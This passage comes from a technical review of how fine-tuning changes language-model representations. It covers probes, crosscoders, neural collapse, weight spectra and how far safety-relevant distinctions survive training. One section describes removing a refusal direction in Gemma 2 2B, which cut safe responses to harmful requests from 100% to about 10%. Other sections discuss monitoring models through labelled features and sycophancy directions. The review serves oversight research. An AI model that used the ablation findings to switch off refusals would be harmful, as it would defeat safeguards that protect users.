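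Training a new dictionary for the fine-tuned model doesn't solve the problem, because its features may not match the old ones. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary for both models. But *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) shows that the penalty used to limit the number of active features can make shared features appear to belong only to the chat model. A different way of limiting that number reduces this error.

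Feature labels also need caution. Chopra reports that four of the ten features most disrupted in layer 22 by the task on logical relations concerned computer code, which the task didn't involve. For a named distinction, features are most useful for identifying possible losses to test. If a feature that used to respond to false claims stops responding, a retrained probe can show whether other features now carry that information.

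### Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe shows what someone could read from a representation, and an intervention tests whether the rest of the network responds to it. Researchers change the activity along the probe's direction while the model is running and watch the output. If r is a direction of length one, the two basic operations on a representation x are:

adding the direction: x + αr

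removing the direction: x − r(r·x)

In the two-unit network, moving a false claim from y = −2 to y = 2 raises the original score by 4. Once the readout uses only x, the same movement doesn't change the score. A probe would give the same result with either readout.

Cacioli altered Llama's internal activity while it compared the sizes of two numbers. At layer 5, pushing the activity along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence by 0.621, compared with 0.009 for random directions. At layer 16, where a probe separated the two kinds of number perfectly, the change was only 0.018. So a distinction can be easiest to read at a layer where it hardly affects the answer. Typical confidence was about 8 on the same scale, so even the effect at layer 5 was modest. The probe's perfect score is also limited evidence, because it came from only seventeen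 numbers in a space of thousands of dimensions.

Galichin and colleagues used the same method to link features to refusals in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They built a direction from 64 features that responded more to harmful requests than to harmless ones in the chat model. Removing it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, and adding it made the model refuse about half of harmless requests. A direction built the same way from the base model's activity had much weaker effects. These results are good evidence that the chat model uses those features when it refuses.

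Interventions can produce both false positives and false negatives. A strong intervention can push the model's activations into a state that no real input produces, where the output changes for reasons unrelated to the distinction. If the output doesn't change, the model may still have used the information at an earlier layer or may hold a second copy of it elsewhere. Comparing the result with pushes of the same size in random directions helps with the first problem, and testing several layers helps with the second.

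### A protocol for one distinction

Suppose a company wants to know whether fine-tuning has damaged a model's ability to tell harmful requests from ones that only sound harmful. The following test combines the relevant measures.

1. Write several hundred pairs of requests that share their alarming words but differ in whether they are harmful. Collect a second set from other authors, for testing only.
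2. Label the same requests for a difference that the fine-tuning rewards and for one that has nothing to do with it, such as length. Train a classifier on the text alone as a further baseline.
3. Fit a probe to the original model, choose its layer and threshold, and confirm that it works on the second set. Then freeze it.
4. Fine-tune several copies with different random seeds. Train another copy for the same number of steps on data that do reward the distinction, to separate the effect of the training signal from the effect of training as such.
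5. Apply the frozen probe to every copy, and record both its AUC and its error rate at the old threshold.
6. Retrain linear and nonlinear probes on every copy, at several layers and with the same number of examples. Convert the results to d′, and compare any fall with the changes in the other labelled differences.
7. Push the activity along the distinction's direction in the original and in each copy, by the distance between the two groups' means in the original. Compare the effect on refusals with that of random directions.
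8. Record how often each copy answers the harmless request in a pair and refuses the harmful one.

The number of requests limits how small a change the test can detect. With 200 requests of each kind and an AUC of 0.90, the margin of error is about ±0.03, a range that corresponds to a d′ between 1.6 and 2.1. Using the same requests for every copy makes comparisons between copies more precise.

No set of probes can prove erasure, so the result in the last row of the table is only consistent with it. More than one row can apply to the same model.

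| Result | Frozen probe | Retrained probes | Push along the distinction's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in place | Works as before | d′ as before | Changes refusals as before |
| Moved | Fails, or needs a new threshold | d′ as before | Works along the new direction |
| Compressed | May work or fail | d′ lower, but above chance | May still change refusals |
| Unused | May work or fail | Above chance | No more effect than a random push, at any layer |
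| Possibly erased | Fails | At chance for every reader and layer tried | No direction left to test |

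## Do networks trained on coarse labels lose the finer ones?

With most training data, nobody knows exactly which differences the training signal ignores. Researchers can choose these differences themselves by merging the detailed labels in an image dataset into broader ones and training a network on the broad labels alone. They then check whether a probe can still recover the detailed labels from the network's representation.

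Suppose a photo shows a cat, and a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.6, "ship" 0.3 and everything else 0.1. Its cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. If cats and ships share a label, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and its loss is only −ln 0.9, or 0.105. *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) gives the general formula:

fine loss = coarse loss + loss within classes

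Here the last term is −ln(0.6/0.9), or about 0.405, which is the loss from confusing cats with ships. Training on the merged label drops this term.

### Neural collapse

In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described a pattern that seems to doom the finer labels. They trained three types of image classifier on seven datasets, with 300 or 350 epochs (passes through the training images). After a network classifies practically every training image correctly, its loss can still fall, because it can become more confident. During this last phase, the last-layer representations settled into a simple arrangement:

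1. The variation within each class shrinks towards zero, so every training image approaches the average position of its class.
2. The class averages become equally long and equally spaced, measured from the overall average. With C classes, the cosine between any two is −1/(C − 1), or −0.25 for five classes.
3. The readout weights for each class line up with that class's average.
4. The network chooses whichever class has the nearest average.

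Taken literally, the first property erases every difference within a class.

But real training only approaches that limit. *Neural Collapse beyond the Unconstrained Features Model* (Wu and Mondelli, 2025) proves for a three-layer network that the remaining variation depends on how much loss and gradient are left. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) points out that a network can also reduce its loss without collapsing. If weight decay applies only to the readout, the network can lower the penalty without changing its outputs by enlarging its representations and shrinking its readout weights to match.

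Even very small variation within a label can preserve a finer distinction. Suppose the images with one label, some of cats and some of ships, lie about 1 from the overall average. Along another direction, the cats lie around 0.01 and the ships around −0.01, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The variance within the label is then 0.01² + 0.002², about one ten-thousandth of the squared distance to the overall average, so the usual measure would show a collapsed class. But d′ between cats and ships is 0.02/0.002, or 10, so a linear reader would almost never confuse them.

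### Ten classes under five labels

In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) looked for traces of the finer classes in a network trained on coarse labels. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and merged the classes into five arbitrary pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, on the five labels until well after it had stopped making errors on the training images.

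The network collapsed as expected. The variation within each label became negligible compared with the distances between labels, and the average positions of the five labels spread out evenly. But two airplanes were still closer together, on average, than an airplane and a dog, even though airplanes and dogs shared a label. During training, the images first formed ten clusters, matching the original classes, and the two clusters under each label moved closer together only later.

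To find out how much information was left, Yang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the ten classes without using their labels:

1. They reduced the representations to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours close.
2. They split the images under each label into two clusters.
3. They trained a linear probe on the full representation to predict which of the ten clusters an image belonged to.
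4. They tested the probe on new photos, matching clusters to original classes in whichever way gave the best score.

The probe classified more than 93% of the new photos correctly, about as many as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. A classifier that identified the five coarse labels perfectly but guessed between the two finer labels in each would score 50%, and choosing the best match could barely raise that score.

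Training had therefore compressed the ignored distinctions without erasing them. The scatter within each original class had shrunk too, so the compression barely reduced a linear probe's accuracy. The structure remained after 1,000 epochs, although the evidence for this is distances and t-SNE plots rather than a probe score.

The result has limits. Yang and colleagues found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. The classes within each of their pairs were also very different. When they trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes in 20 natural groups, some classes blended together in the plots. Bicycles mixed with motorcycles, though not with buses or trains, and crabs mixed with lobsters. Merging the same hundred classes at random left them much better separated.

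A trained probe might still have told the crabs from the lobsters. But the plots give overseers reason to worry, because a harmful request and a harmless one with the same wording are similar, as crabs and lobsters are.

### Features that training suppresses

Three years earlier, Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, had found clear losses. Each of their images combined a shape, a texture and a colour. They trained networks to name just one of the three, then used linear probes to try to read the other two. Their baseline was the same networks before any training.

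Even networks with random weights preserved enough of the image for probes to read all three features at better than chance. Training made the feature that mattered for the task easier to read. The other two stayed above chance but became harder to read than in the untrained networks, so training had suppressed them.

When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, the networks favoured colour, and in some layers shape became harder to read than before training. The networks usually favoured the feature that was easier to read at the start. Rewarding a distinction may therefore not preserve it if an easier cue earns the same reward.

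The case closest to erasure was a small network with 32 binary inputs. Half of the inputs carried an easy feature, which a weighted sum could extract. The other half carried a hard feature, which depended on a combination of inputs and had no linear relation to any single one. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network relied on the easy feature even when it matched only 80% of the time. Probes could then no longer read the hard feature reliably, and nonlinear probes did little better.

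However, probes could still read individual inputs with about 80% accuracy. The network had kept much of the information needed to compute the feature but didn't compute it, which is closer to failing to learn a distinction than to losing one. Fine-tuning, by contrast, starts from a model that may already have learned the distinction.

### Class collapse

Some of the largest losses of finer distinctions come from supervised contrastive learning, which directly scores the distances between representations. It pulls together examples with the same label and pushes apart those with different labels. The self-supervised version uses no labels and instead pulls together altered copies of one image, such as two different crops, and pushes apart different images. Researchers use the term class collapse for cases where the supervised version makes the subclasses within a class indistinguishable.

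*Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on coarse labels, combining each contrastive loss with an ordinary cross-entropy loss. It then froze the networks and fitted linear probes to the finer labels. The table gives the probes' accuracy.

| Images | Coarse labels | Fine labels | Supervised contrastive | Self-supervised contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animal or vehicle) | 2 | 10 | 51.8% | 77.6% |
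| Handwritten digits (below 5 or not) | 2 | 10 | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 56.1% | 60.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 67 | 200 | 43.9% | 44.9% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the large loss on CIFAR-10 to the number of labels, since a network with only two classes collapses more easily. That can't be the whole explanation, because the digits also had two labels and lost only three points. The finer distinctions in CIFAR-10 were also far from erased, since the score was still 51.8%. Always guessing the same animal for animal photos and the same vehicle for vehicle photos would score 20%.

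Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, trained ResNet-18 on the 20 broad labels of CIFAR-100 and regularly tested how well a linear probe could recover the 100 finer ones. The probe's accuracy rose for about 200 epochs, reaching about 80% for some classes, and then fell to a low level. Accuracy on the broad labels never dropped, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen no sign that the network was losing the finer distinctions.

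In a comparison of training losses on the same dataset, a linear probe for the finer labels reached 26.1% accuracy after supervised contrastive training and 41.4% when a self-supervised term was added. Identifying the broad label perfectly and guessing the finer one would give 20%, so the first network had lost nearly all the finer detail that a linear probe could use. Chen and colleagues' probes reached 56.1% after supervised contrastive training on the same 20 labels, so other details of the training evidently matter a lot.

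Xue and colleagues also studied a simplified linear network mathematically. Every solution with the lowest possible loss merges the subclasses on the training images. Some of these solutions still separate the subclasses on new images, but the one with the smallest weights does not. Xue and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent, which tends towards simple solutions, gradually unlearns the subclasses for this reason.

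Collapse on training images is poor evidence of collapse on new ones. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that ResNet-18 collapsed on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images. In several settings, networks that collapsed more in training performed worse on new images and new tasks.

### Why the results differ

The choice of loss probably explains part of the disagreement. Supervised contrastive training directly penalises distance between examples that share a label. Cross-entropy mainly requires that a readout can separate the labels, so it puts less direct pressure on differences within each label. Supervised fine-tuning of language models uses cross-entropy, which makes the finer distinctions more likely to survive.

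Networks also retain finer distinctions better when the inputs grouped under one label look very different, when there are many labels, when the features are easy to compute, and when training is short. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests often takes little training, which helps preserve these distinctions, but it may involve few kinds of answer and very similar inputs, which would make them easier to lose.

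The degree of collapse also depends on the layer. *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) cites earlier work that found weaker collapse in intermediate layers. It also compares maps of how the units in each layer are active together, and finds that these maps vary more within a class as the last layer collapses. A monitor that reads an earlier layer may therefore detect a distinction that is hard to find in the last one.

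Coarse training can also reorganise detail instead of removing it. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, trained hundreds of networks from scratch on 2 to 64 broad image classes. The broad classes moved further apart, and the representations differed from those of a thousand-class network by more than the loss of some dimensions. They also compared the networks with about 4.7 million human judgements of which of three objects was the odd one out. A network trained on eight classes matched the human pattern of similarities better than one trained on a thousand.

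This was true for all ten of the broad categories Mehta and Bonner examined, such as animals and food. The eight-class network agreed so well with people about the structure within these categories that coarse training is unlikely to have removed all of it. However, they measured similarity and did not test how well a probe could recover the thousand original classes.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

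Medical researchers encountered this problem before neural collapse was named. A label such as "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edges. A classifier can do well on such a label on average but badly on a subgroup that nobody labelled. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem hidden stratification. The paper measured it in three ways: adding the missing labels, examining the classifier's errors, and using an algorithm to look for subgroups. It found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subgroups.

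One classifier was much worse at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays without a chest drain. A drain is the usual treatment, so the classifier did worse on the patients who still needed a diagnosis.

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) argues that the network can't have erased a subgroup of this kind. If collapsed-lung images with and without drains had identical distributions in the representation, the classifier would miss both equally often. So if error rates differ between subgroups of one class, the subgroups can be told apart from the representation to some degree.

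The guarantee is weak, though. If the error rates were 10% and 30%, a reader given only the list of cases the classifier got wrong would have an AUC of just 0.60.

Sohoni and colleagues recovered subgroups by training a classifier normally and then clustering its last-layer representations within each class. They applied this to photos of skin lesions, where the classifier's overall AUC was 0.957. Nearly half of the benign images contained a brightly coloured patch, which made them easy to classify. The AUC was 0.922 without those images, and 0.875 for benign lesions that had needed a biopsy to diagnose.

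The clusters separated images with and without a patch almost perfectly, although the training labels did not indicate patches. In 70% of runs, the method also found a cluster in which at least 77% of the lesions had needed a biopsy, compared with under 7% in each other cluster. The network had kept the distinction between easy and difficult cases after training on the labels "benign" and "malignant".

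Recovery worked less well on faces. A classifier trained to detect blond hair correctly classified 95.7% of faces overall but only 40.3% of blond men, who made up 6% of the blond faces. The cluster that best matched the blond men contained 88% of them, but they made up only 14% of the cluster. Sohoni and colleagues then retrained the classifier to do well on its worst cluster, which raised its accuracy on blond men to 53.7%.

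*Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that methods for protecting subgroups usually assume that developers can identify those subgroups, which is often impossible when records about patients or scanners are missing. Clustering may not solve this. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance differences, such as how a hospital took the image. If those differences cause the failures, the failing images may not form a visible cluster.

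### Tests on pretrained models

Most of these networks were trained from scratch rather than fine-tuned. Sohoni and colleagues found a hint that narrow training can lose finer distinctions. When they clustered the faces using a broadly pretrained image model instead of the hair classifier, blond men made up 93% of the best-matching cluster, and retraining then brought accuracy on them to 87.3%. The hair classifier's representation had evidently separated this group less clearly than the broader model's did, though a probe trained on labelled examples might have done better than clustering. On the other three datasets, the classifiers' own representations gave better results than the pretrained model's.

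The closest recent test of neural collapse itself is *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025). It tracked the variation within classes while BERT-Base, a pretrained language model, was trained on two text classification tasks and ResNet-50 on two image tasks. It found no strong evidence of collapse on any of the four tasks within the standard number of training steps.

*Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) studies models pretrained without labels and measures variation only along the directions that a particular decision needs. It argues that overall collapse is the wrong thing to look for. A model can make a decision reliably if it varies little in those directions, even if it varies a lot in others.

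None of these studies fine-tuned a pretrained model on merged labels until it collapsed and then probed for the original labels. Such a model might keep the finer distinctions better than one trained from scratch, because it starts with them, or it might do worse on distinctions as slight as that between a crab and a lobster. Papyan and colleagues trained their networks on each image hundreds of times, while language models are often fine-tuned on each example only a few times, which makes full collapse much less likely.

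## What does fine-tuning change inside a language model?

Fine-tuning a language model differs from training an image classifier on coarse labels because the model starts with a rich representation and post-training applies several methods in a row. Researchers have tracked how many directions the representation uses during this process, where those directions point, how the weights change and which features are active. These studies describe overall changes to the model, and none isolates a distinction that the training signal ignored. Even a small overall change can remove an important distinction.

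### Effective rank over three stages

Tülu 3.1 is an open model with 8 billion weights. Its developers made it from Llama 3.1 8B by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). At successive points in this training, Li and colleagues calculated the effective rank of the last layer's representations, which is roughly the number of directions they spread over. The effective rank rose steadily during SFT and DPO and fell steadily during RLVR.

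The rank rose under DPO, one of the three stages, so fine-tuning does not always compress representations. Li and colleagues explain the rise by showing that DPO's loss has the form of a contrastive loss with one negative example. DPO separates a preferred answer from a rejected answer to the same prompt. It has no term that pulls all preferred answers together, unlike the supervised contrastive training that merged subclasses in image classifiers.

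The researchers suspect that supervised fine-tuning widens the representation because the model memorises particular instructions and answers. To look for a downside, they fine-tuned a smaller model, OLMo-2 1B, from different points in its pretraining. With later starting points, the model got better at predicting answers like those in its fine-tuning data, but its predictions on another dataset did not improve. This fits their explanation, but later starting points also differ in many other ways, and the researchers describe their findings as mainly correlational.

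The fall in rank under RLVR coincided with a change in how the model solved problems from a mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model solved more problems than its predecessor from the DPO stage when given 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when given 256. A problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct, so a model can do better with 16 attempts and worse with 256 by concentrating on fewer kinds of solution. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of its attempts, and RLVR raises that rate to 50% for one problem and lowers it to zero for the other. The average chance of solving a problem then rises from 28% to 50% with 16 attempts, but falls from 99% to 50% with 256.

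A solution that no longer appears in the output may still be present in the representation, and a fall in effective rank doesn't show whether it is. The rank can fall even if the variance doesn't shrink in any direction. If a representation has a variance of 5 along each of two directions, its effective rank is 2. If the variance along one direction grows to 20 and the other stays the same, the rank falls to 1.65.

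### The directions behind two behaviours

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, tracked the directions linked to sycophancy and to repetition, in which a model gets stuck writing the same text over and over. Their method has four steps.

1. Collect examples in which the model shows the behaviour and examples in which it doesn't.
2. Train a classifier that picks out the few units whose activity best predicts the behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B, it picked 26 units for repetition and 92 for sycophancy.
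3. Find the directions along which the activity of those units varies most. Together, these directions form a subspace, a flat slice through the space of possible activity.
4. Find the corresponding subspace in each fine-tuned version and compare it with the original.

The comparison uses the angles between the two subspaces. The smallest angle between a direction in one and a direction in the other is θ₁. The next smallest, among directions perpendicular to the pair already chosen, is θ₂, and so on up to the number of dimensions r. Then:

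overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θᵣ) / r

Identical subspaces have an overlap of 1 and perpendicular ones have an overlap of 0. Two planes that share a line but are tilted 60 degrees apart have an overlap of (1 + 0.25)/2, or 0.625. Unrelated subspaces usually score above 0, because the average overlap of two random ones is r divided by the number of units, or 0.35 for nine directions among 26 units.

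Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, which gave four experiments for each training method. The table gives the average overlap and angle. Its last column compares how well the original and new subspaces separate examples with the behaviour from examples without it.

| Training | Overlap with the original | Average angle | Separation in the old subspace, as a share of the new one's |
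|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.745 | 25° | 81% to 97% |
| DPO | 0.939 | 8° | 100% to 110% |
| SFT, then DPO | 0.632 | 33° | 71% to 90% |

They conclude that SFT tends to rewrite the geometry of a behaviour, while training on rewards or preferences mostly reweights it. The contrast comes from a simple model of how the behaviour arises:

P(behaviour) ≈ σ(β·(z + τ))

Here z is the position of the model's activity within the subspace, β is how strongly the output responds to that position, and τ is a threshold. Rewriting moves the subspace, while reweighting leaves it in place but changes z, β or τ. If β fell to zero, the output would no longer depend on the distinction.

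"Rewriting" is a strong word for what happened under SFT. The separation scores are squared distances between the two groups, relative to the spread within them, so they correspond to d′ squared. Measured by d′, the original subspace kept 90% to 98% of the separation available in the new one, which is close to what Tsatsos found for harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' subspaces contain the directions with the most variance, which need not be the ones that best separate the behaviour, so the original subspace could sometimes do better than the new one.

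Running DPO after SFT moved the subspace further from the original, increasing the average angle from 25 to 33 degrees. DPO also caused an 8-degree rotation when it started from the base model, so it seems to cause a small rotation wherever it starts.

The evidence for the other half of the contrast is weaker. The subspace stayed stable under DPO, so something other than a large rotation changed the behaviour, but Wang and colleagues' estimates of z and β varied with the behaviour and the estimation method. Their controlled experiments also used only one model and compared SFT only with DPO, so they provide little evidence about RLVR.

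For overseers, the larger limitation is that the training data directly targeted the behaviours. Training a model to be less sycophantic encourages it to keep representing the difference between sycophantic and other answers. The experiments therefore show only what happens to distinctions that training directly targets. Other distinctions might rotate less, because the loss doesn't act on them directly, or degrade more, because nothing in the loss preserves them.

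### Why the two measures disagree

Effective rank rose under both SFT and DPO, but the two methods gave opposite results for overlap. These results are compatible because effective rank measures how many directions a representation varies along, not which ones. In the following example, a representation can vary along three directions, A, B and C, and overlap compares its two main directions before and after training.

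| Representation | Variance along A, B, C | Effective rank | Overlap with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 1, 0 | 1.38 | 1 |
| After training that evens out the variance | 5, 5, 0 | 2.00 | 1 |
| After training that adopts a new direction | 5, 0, 5 | 2.00 | 0.5 |

The rank rises by the same amount in both cases. If the difference between true and merely convincing claims lay along B, the training in the middle row would have made that difference easier to read, and the training in the last row would have erased it. SFT can therefore raise a representation's rank and move its directions at the same time. Li and colleagues measured the whole last layer, whereas Wang and colleagues measured a few dozen units chosen for one behaviour.

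### The dispute over weights

Researchers can also compare a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, without running the model at all. The weights form large tables of numbers called matrices, and singular value decomposition splits any matrix W into a sum of simple routes:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each route measures how much of one pattern v is in its input, multiplies that amount by a strength σ, and adds an output pattern u in proportion to the result. (The S-shaped curve is also written σ but is unrelated.) The matrix's spectrum is the list of these strengths from largest to smallest.

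Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, found that SFT distorts the spectrum while RLVR preserves it. They measured how far the patterns of the strongest routes rotated, and how much the strengths changed:

shift = ‖new strengths − old strengths‖ / ‖old strengths‖

In a Qwen3 8B model trained with SFT and then RLVR, SFT caused much larger changes than RLVR on both measures. SFT also caused much larger changes than reinforcement learning in a comparison of two Qwen3 14B models with similar mathematics scores, one trained with each method. DPO and a related preference method left the weights about as stable as RLVR did.

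Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to where the answers come from. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and each update keeps its output probabilities close to what they were. SFT pulls the model towards answers that someone else wrote. They argue that the structure of the pretrained weights then steers the small updates of reinforcement learning away from the directions in which those weights have the strongest effect. To test this, they rotated the weights of some layers without changing the network's output. Reinforcement learning usually changes much the same weights from one run to the next, but in the rotated layers this overlap fell to chance.

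Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, disagree that the spectrum distinguishes SFT from reinforcement learning. They examined 12 series of models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights, trained by various combinations of the two methods. The cosine similarity between the lists of strengths before and after training was above 0.9999 in every case, for both methods.

Part of the conflict comes from the choice of measure. If every strength grows by 10%, the cosine similarity is exactly 1, but Zhu and colleagues' shift is 0.1. Qi and colleagues report that large updates do tend to rescale all the strengths by nearly the same factor. SFT also makes much larger changes overall. In series where reinforcement learning followed SFT, the reinforcement learning update was only 0.4% to 17% as large as the two updates combined. SFT can therefore change the spectrum far more than RLVR does and still leave its shape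 almost intact.

Some disagreement remains about how much the training method matters. In a controlled comparison by Qi and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from the same starting model changed the weights by nearly the same amount and in nearly the same direction. They conclude that the data and the amount of training matter more than the method. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of two 14B models, matched on mathematics scores, suggests the opposite. Two comparisons are too few to settle the question.

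Qi and colleagues also tested which changes produce the gains from post-training. They took 25 cases in which training had raised a model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks by at least one point, and undid only the changes in the routes' strength. In 24 of the 25, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's. The exception was a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, which is more than 400 times larger. The small model lost 20.3 points and often kept reconsidering earlier steps without giving a final answer. In most of the other cases, the changes in strength were so small that removing a random change of the same size also did little harm. Most of the gain came from changes in which inputs the routes connect to which outputs.

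So a stable spectrum is poor evidence that a model still computes what it used to, and even weaker evidence that it has kept a particular distinction. Suppose a matrix has 4,096 routes, all with a strength of 1 except one with a strength of 0.5. Suppose also that only the weaker route carries the difference between authorised and unauthorised actions. If fine-tuning deletes that route, the cosine similarity between the old and new strengths is 0.99997 and the shift is under 1%. The matrix would look almost unchanged on both teams' measures.

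The total size of a weight change does not reliably predict how well a model generalises. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights have moved equally far in narrow fine-tuning can differ greatly in this respect.

### Old features in new roles

Galichin and colleagues use sparse autoencoders to argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features become active and creates few new ones, a pattern they call feature drift. They ran six base models and their chat versions on the same text and picked out the tokens where the two versions' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up about 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on the layer.

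Base-model features accounted for part of the change at those tokens. When a dictionary trained on the base model was used to describe the chat models' activity there, its squared error was only 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the base and chat versions. It should have done badly if the chat models had developed entirely new features. A good deal of the change remained unexplained, though some of that is the ordinary imprecision of such dictionaries.

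Refusal shows the same pattern. Of the 64 features that Galichin and colleagues linked to refusal in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, only five were also among the 64 that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the base model. The other features evidently used to respond to something else. Even the best combination of the 64 refusal features had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the full direction that controls refusal, so refusal may also involve features that the old dictionary lacks.

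This drift is a problem for overseers who monitor a model through labelled features. If fine-tuning changes which inputs a feature responds to, the feature's label may be wrong for the fine-tuned model, even though the dictionary still reconstructs the model's activity well.

Studies of SFT on reasoning disagree about how widespread the changes are. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on mathematical reasoning and found changes mainly in a small subset of features. Chopra found much broader disruption, although the dictionary's thresholds may exaggerate it. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* reports that reasoning SFT repurposes shared features and suppresses features found only in the base model, while general performance drops severely.

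Suppressed features are the most direct sign in these studies that a model may have lost information. But the last study relies on crosscoders, which can make shared features look specific to one model. Checking whether the information itself is gone would require retrained probes.

### What reinforcement learning amplifies

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 1.5B to solve mathematics problems, saving 13 versions during training. To avoid the problem of an outdated dictionary, they trained one dictionary on activity from all the versions, so that each feature stood for the same direction throughout. They then compared each feature's average activity before and after training.

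Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest change was more than four times greater in layer 27, near the output, than in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic symbols, the markers around formulas, and the starts of new paragraphs and reasoning steps. Those that grew weaker responded to connecting text and to the things and units a problem is about.

The weakening of features for things and units comes closest to a lost distinction, since it could mean that the model distinguishes less sharply between, say, kilograms and metres. However, the researchers measured activity at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. A weaker feature at that point may mean only that the model has become less likely to begin by restating the problem. The researchers also averaged the activity over all problems, so their result doesn't show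 whether the feature still responds differently to different problems.

To find out what the stronger features do, Du and colleagues added those features' directions to the original model's activity. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, slightly more than the 17.5% achieved by reinforcement learning. The share that were correct in any format changed much less. Early reinforcement learning had therefore mostly taught the model to put answers in a form the grader could read. Another 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning also improved the model's mathematics, raising the share of correct answers in any format from 30.0% to 40.8%.

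They also examined 29 problems that a related model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, when it gave its single most likely answer. The original model solved all 29 at least once in 64 random attempts. As in Li and colleagues' result for 16 attempts, training made the model more likely to give answers it could already produce. But the 29 problems include only cases where training helped. Problems that a model could solve before training but not afterwards would be better evidence about lost distinctions, and Li and colleagues' result for 256 attempts suggests that some exist.

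### Several fine-tuning stages in a row

Damage too small to notice in one stage could build up over many. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a model that went through four rounds of SFT. The table shows effective rank as a share of its maximum, and the last column shows the model's score after brief training on an unfamiliar task.

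| Stage | Effective rank | Score on a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.74 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 66.8 |
| Computer code | 0.63 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 60.7 |

If these figures are right, each stage leaves the model with fewer directions and less ability to learn something new. They also contradict Li and colleagues' finding that SFT raises effective rank. The two teams used different models, and Li and colleagues measured rank on the last token of each text, while Liu and colleagues used tokens from throughout. Most of Liu and colleagues' experiments also trained small added matrices instead of all the weights. Any of these differences might explain the contradiction.

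There are stronger reasons for caution. Most of the models had only 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The paper says it will give confidence intervals from repeated runs, but its results tables contain none. Its account of the robustness checks lists how each outcome should be interpreted, and its statistical section lists the "evidence needed" for each claim, so both read more like a plan for a study than a report of one. The paper also says that the score on the trained tasks improved at every stage, but by its own figures the score fell from 67.5 to 66.9 after training on code.

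Even a confirmed fall in rank would not show what the model had lost. Liu and colleagues point out that a training stage can lower the rank of a representation while making subjects such as mathematics and code easier to tell apart.

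## Do the distinctions that matter for safety survive fine-tuning?

Researchers have also tested individual distinctions that matter for safety, and none of their studies shows that fine-tuning erased one. More often, the information stays in the model but the output depends on it less. The table gives the classification that best fits the evidence for each distinction.

| Distinction | Recoverable after fine-tuning? | Effect on the output after fine-tuning | Classification |
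|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or harmless request | Yes | Refusals can stop depending on it | Unused by refusals, perhaps also compressed |
| True or false statement | Yes, but in a new direction for lies that please a user | True-or-false answers still depend on it | Kept |
| Believed or merely asserted | Probably | Claims depend on it less | Partly unused |
| Known or guessed | No direct test | Confidence is a poorer guide | Compressed or unused |
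| Agreement on facts or on opinions | Yes, more clearly in some models | No comparison with base models | Unclassified |
| Variety of concepts | No direct test | Answers vary less | Unclassified |

### Harmful or harmless

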